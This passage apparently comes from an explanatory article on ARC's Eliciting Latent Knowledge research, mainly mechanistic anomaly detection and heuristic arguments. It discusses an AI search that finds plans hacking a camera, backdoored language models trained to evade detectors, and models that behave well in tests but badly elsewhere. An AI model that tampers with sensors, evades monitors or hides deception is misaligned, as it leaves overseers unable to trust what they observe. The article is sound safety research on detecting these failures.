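The difficulty is defining "explain", since nobody expects to prove that diamonds stay put in a detailed simulation of physics. ARC therefore wanted a standard of argument weaker than proof, and described the problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument of this kind treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, so later arguments can overturn its conclusion. In an interview with Filan (2023), the paper's co-author Mark Xu discusses the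 hope that such arguments would define "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a small example in which scientists observe a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of time steps, but this happens on 0.01 per cent. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they have trained a model that reproduces the pattern. They don't know that the object is a five-cell glider.

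The explanation starts by treating all cells as independent. If 10 per cent of cells are alive at the start, about 5 per cent should be alive after one step and 0.75 per cent after two. This argument gives no connection between the sensors. To improve it, one adds a chain of events:

- The five cells of a glider appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004 per cent for each starting position.
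- The cells in its path are probably empty.
- The rules of the game then carry the glider through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

The predicted rate is now 0.004 per cent, within a factor of three of the real one. The explanation also works as a detector, because a program can check for any new A-B pattern whether those five cells appeared and the path was clear, without anyone understanding what a glider is.

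A realistic explanation would include other causes. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent of the correlation between the sensors, and a different pattern called an acorn accounts for the rest. In 2021 ARC hoped to use the simplest argument that covers most of the effect, but that argument might leave out the acorns. ARC later still thought this approach better than the other penalties on reporters, but no longer believed that it always works. The more cautious replacement flags a new case if any argument explains at least 99.9 per cent of the training pattern without explaining that case. An argument that omits the acorns still explains 99.99 per cent, so the method flags every acorn.

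### Good plans that look like anomalies

But a good plan can also be unusual. The invented figures below show why a diamond appears safe in two training sets, again with a threshold of 99.9 per cent.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set with robberies | Training set with almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.98% |
| A defence stops the robber | 4.99% | 0.01% |
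| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the first training set, an explanation can leave out tampering but not the defence, so the method flags only tampering. With the second, an explanation can leave out either one, so the method flags an effective new defence as well as a hacked camera. The Alignment Research Center notes that such a system could still do some superhuman things by familiar means. But ELK requires correct answers about unfamiliar situations, which a method that flags everything new doesn't provide.

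ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If no robber comes, or a defence stops one, the diamond stays in place and its presence affects both the camera and the plate. Tampering affects the two readings by a different route, so trainers could look for the latest common cause of the readings. An acceptable explanation would have to account for both the correlation in training and each reading on the new input. The method would flag the input only if such an explanation could still fail to account for why the new readings agree. However, it isn't clear what a correlation means for a single input, and ARC set the idea aside until it understood explanations better.

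Another obstacle is that any new input could be made to look suspicious. If the input has a property that is rare in training, such as one particular cell being alive, the argument about gliders can be split so that one half covers inputs with the property and the other covers inputs without it. The second half alone explains nearly all the training data but doesn't apply to the new input. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from a single argument that never mentions the property and allowing only parts of that argument.

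If all this worked, a strawberry that a robot picks from a field would count as a strawberry, but an atom-by-atom copy would not. The copy's colour, flavour and seeds would occur together only because someone had copied them. The glider post reports that this result first seemed like a bug, but later seemed exactly right.

### Prime numbers and their impostors

A test that detects different reasons for consistency also has to run in a reasonable time. ARC hoped that anyone could efficiently tell two sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart, and looked for counterexamples in mathematics. The best candidate was the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number *a* and checks whether the number being tested, *n*, divides *a*ⁿ − *a*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers.

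The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 561 − 1 = 560. A prime passes for a much less coincidental reason, since its only prime factor is itself. An AI that used only this test to search for primes with some other rare property might return Carmichael numbers, much as the SmartVault's search can return plans that hack the camera.

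Mathematicians have efficient tests that separate the two. But people knew the Fermat test long before they had a better one, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive the better test from it. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacks an efficient test to separate them. Even so, he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

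One commenter thought that a predictor in this position lacks a capability, like one that has never seen evidence of some kinds of tampering. Christiano replied that he was worried about a predictor that correctly forecasts that tampering will look good, because a search can then find the tampering and use it. If such a predictor doesn't count as knowing about the tampering, ARC's own definition of ELK would excuse the predictor. Christiano was reluctant to accept this excuse while "knowledge" remained so vague, because the system could do the same damage either way. One fallback is to make sensors so robust that only a deliberate effort can fool them.

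Finding the explanations might also be hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that finding them is a modest goal by the standards of interpretability, so if it is intractable, other attempts to understand networks are unlikely to succeed either. ARC also noted that in the cases where its own methods for finding explanations failed, gradient descent might be unable to learn a direct translator even from correct labels.

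### Tests on trained models

Experimenters have gone ahead without a generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* acknowledges that none exists and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many detectors on "quirky" language models like those Mallen and colleagues probed. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was reliable on all of them. The method may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but it isn't ready for high-stakes uses.

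Results on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are much better. ARC had recommended backdoors as a first test because it's easy to tell whether a detector works. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that slightly changes a model's parameters and tracks how the loss on each input changes. Losses should change together on inputs that the model handles with the same mechanism, so the method flags any input whose loss doesn't change together with the loss on any trusted input. It achieved the best results so far on standard image benchmarks and near-perfect detection on language models, including models that attackers had trained to evade detectors of unusual activations.

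This is good evidence that a detector can separate mechanisms in real networks without human-readable explanations. The method also flags inputs that are merely unlike the training data, which is useful for security but is the same difficulty ARC had with the unfamiliar defence.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved further from reporters in its own research. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new, more concrete goal, to beat random sampling at estimating what a neural network will do. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the matching sampling principle as a conjecture. Under this principle, any quantity that one can estimate by sampling should have a "mechanistic" estimate that is at least as good.

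In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written in 2026, Michael Winer illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even and 470 odd, for a total of +60. Then:

- sampling estimate: 60 / 1,000 = 0.06
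- mechanistic estimate: 60 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000006

The sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the scores should balance, and corrects it only for the numbers checked. If that argument is wrong, the estimate could be badly wrong too, but ARC expects that a better argument would then exist. The mechanistic approach is appealing for AI safety because a model may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, and an estimate that never extrapolates from the tests is less likely to be wrong about such a model.

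The main success so far of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, over random inputs. It reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. That accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, though, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding and using such structure. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

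A problem similar to the obfuscated human simulator arises if an adversary can scramble a finished network's weights, because it might then be impossible to work out from the weights alone how the network works. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of this programme closest to ELK, is mostly on hold. Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says he can't "even begin to articulate" how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the change by saying that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models.

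### What counts as explained

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some facts about a model's behaviour have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its data. But if an explanation can take such regularities as given, it might also take as given that "the model behaves nicely when asked", and so could miss deception. He saw no way to make a method explain deception while leaving the harmless regularities unexplained.

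Hilton replied that a theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. He later conceded that no realistic application could avoid the question of regularities.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's position had become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about the outside data. For a network with a trillion parameters, it wants one explanation with about a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about the network. It prefers simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack". This preference should rule out "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

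Christiano's answer deals with the objection better than the earlier plan did, but its goal is far more ambitious. It also resembles the argument behind ARC's first penalty, which fails whenever the human simulator is simpler than the truth. Christiano thinks ARC could test his answer quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet.

Christiano wrote *Returning to ARC* (2026) when he came back as executive director. He says the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent, and says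 that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He still believes that explanations could help define training objectives in terms of what causes people's observations, which is the idea from the vault, but ARC has spent little time on it recently.

### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and colleagues at ARC were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard. This forecast was at best half right. They did get a clearer account of what their favourite approach needed: a definition of explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to apply them to new inputs. But they had finished none of these by then, and they still couldn't say whether ELK had a fundamental obstacle.

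Christiano also gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would change the whole picture. That progress is better counted as not having happened, which was the likelier outcome at 25 per cent. ARC did largely stop designing penalties for reporters, but it did so because it chose a different approach, before that approach had solved any version of the problem.

The 2021 report predicted, less formally, that if its authors eventually got stuck, their position would look very different by then. This prediction has held up better, since their research programme is now about estimating the outputs of random networks.

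The remaining forecast, about a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, is still open because ARC has neither found a solution nor shown that none exists. Christiano's 10 per cent figure from 2026 doesn't update this forecast, because that figure is about whether one organisation will reach a broader goal before time runs out.
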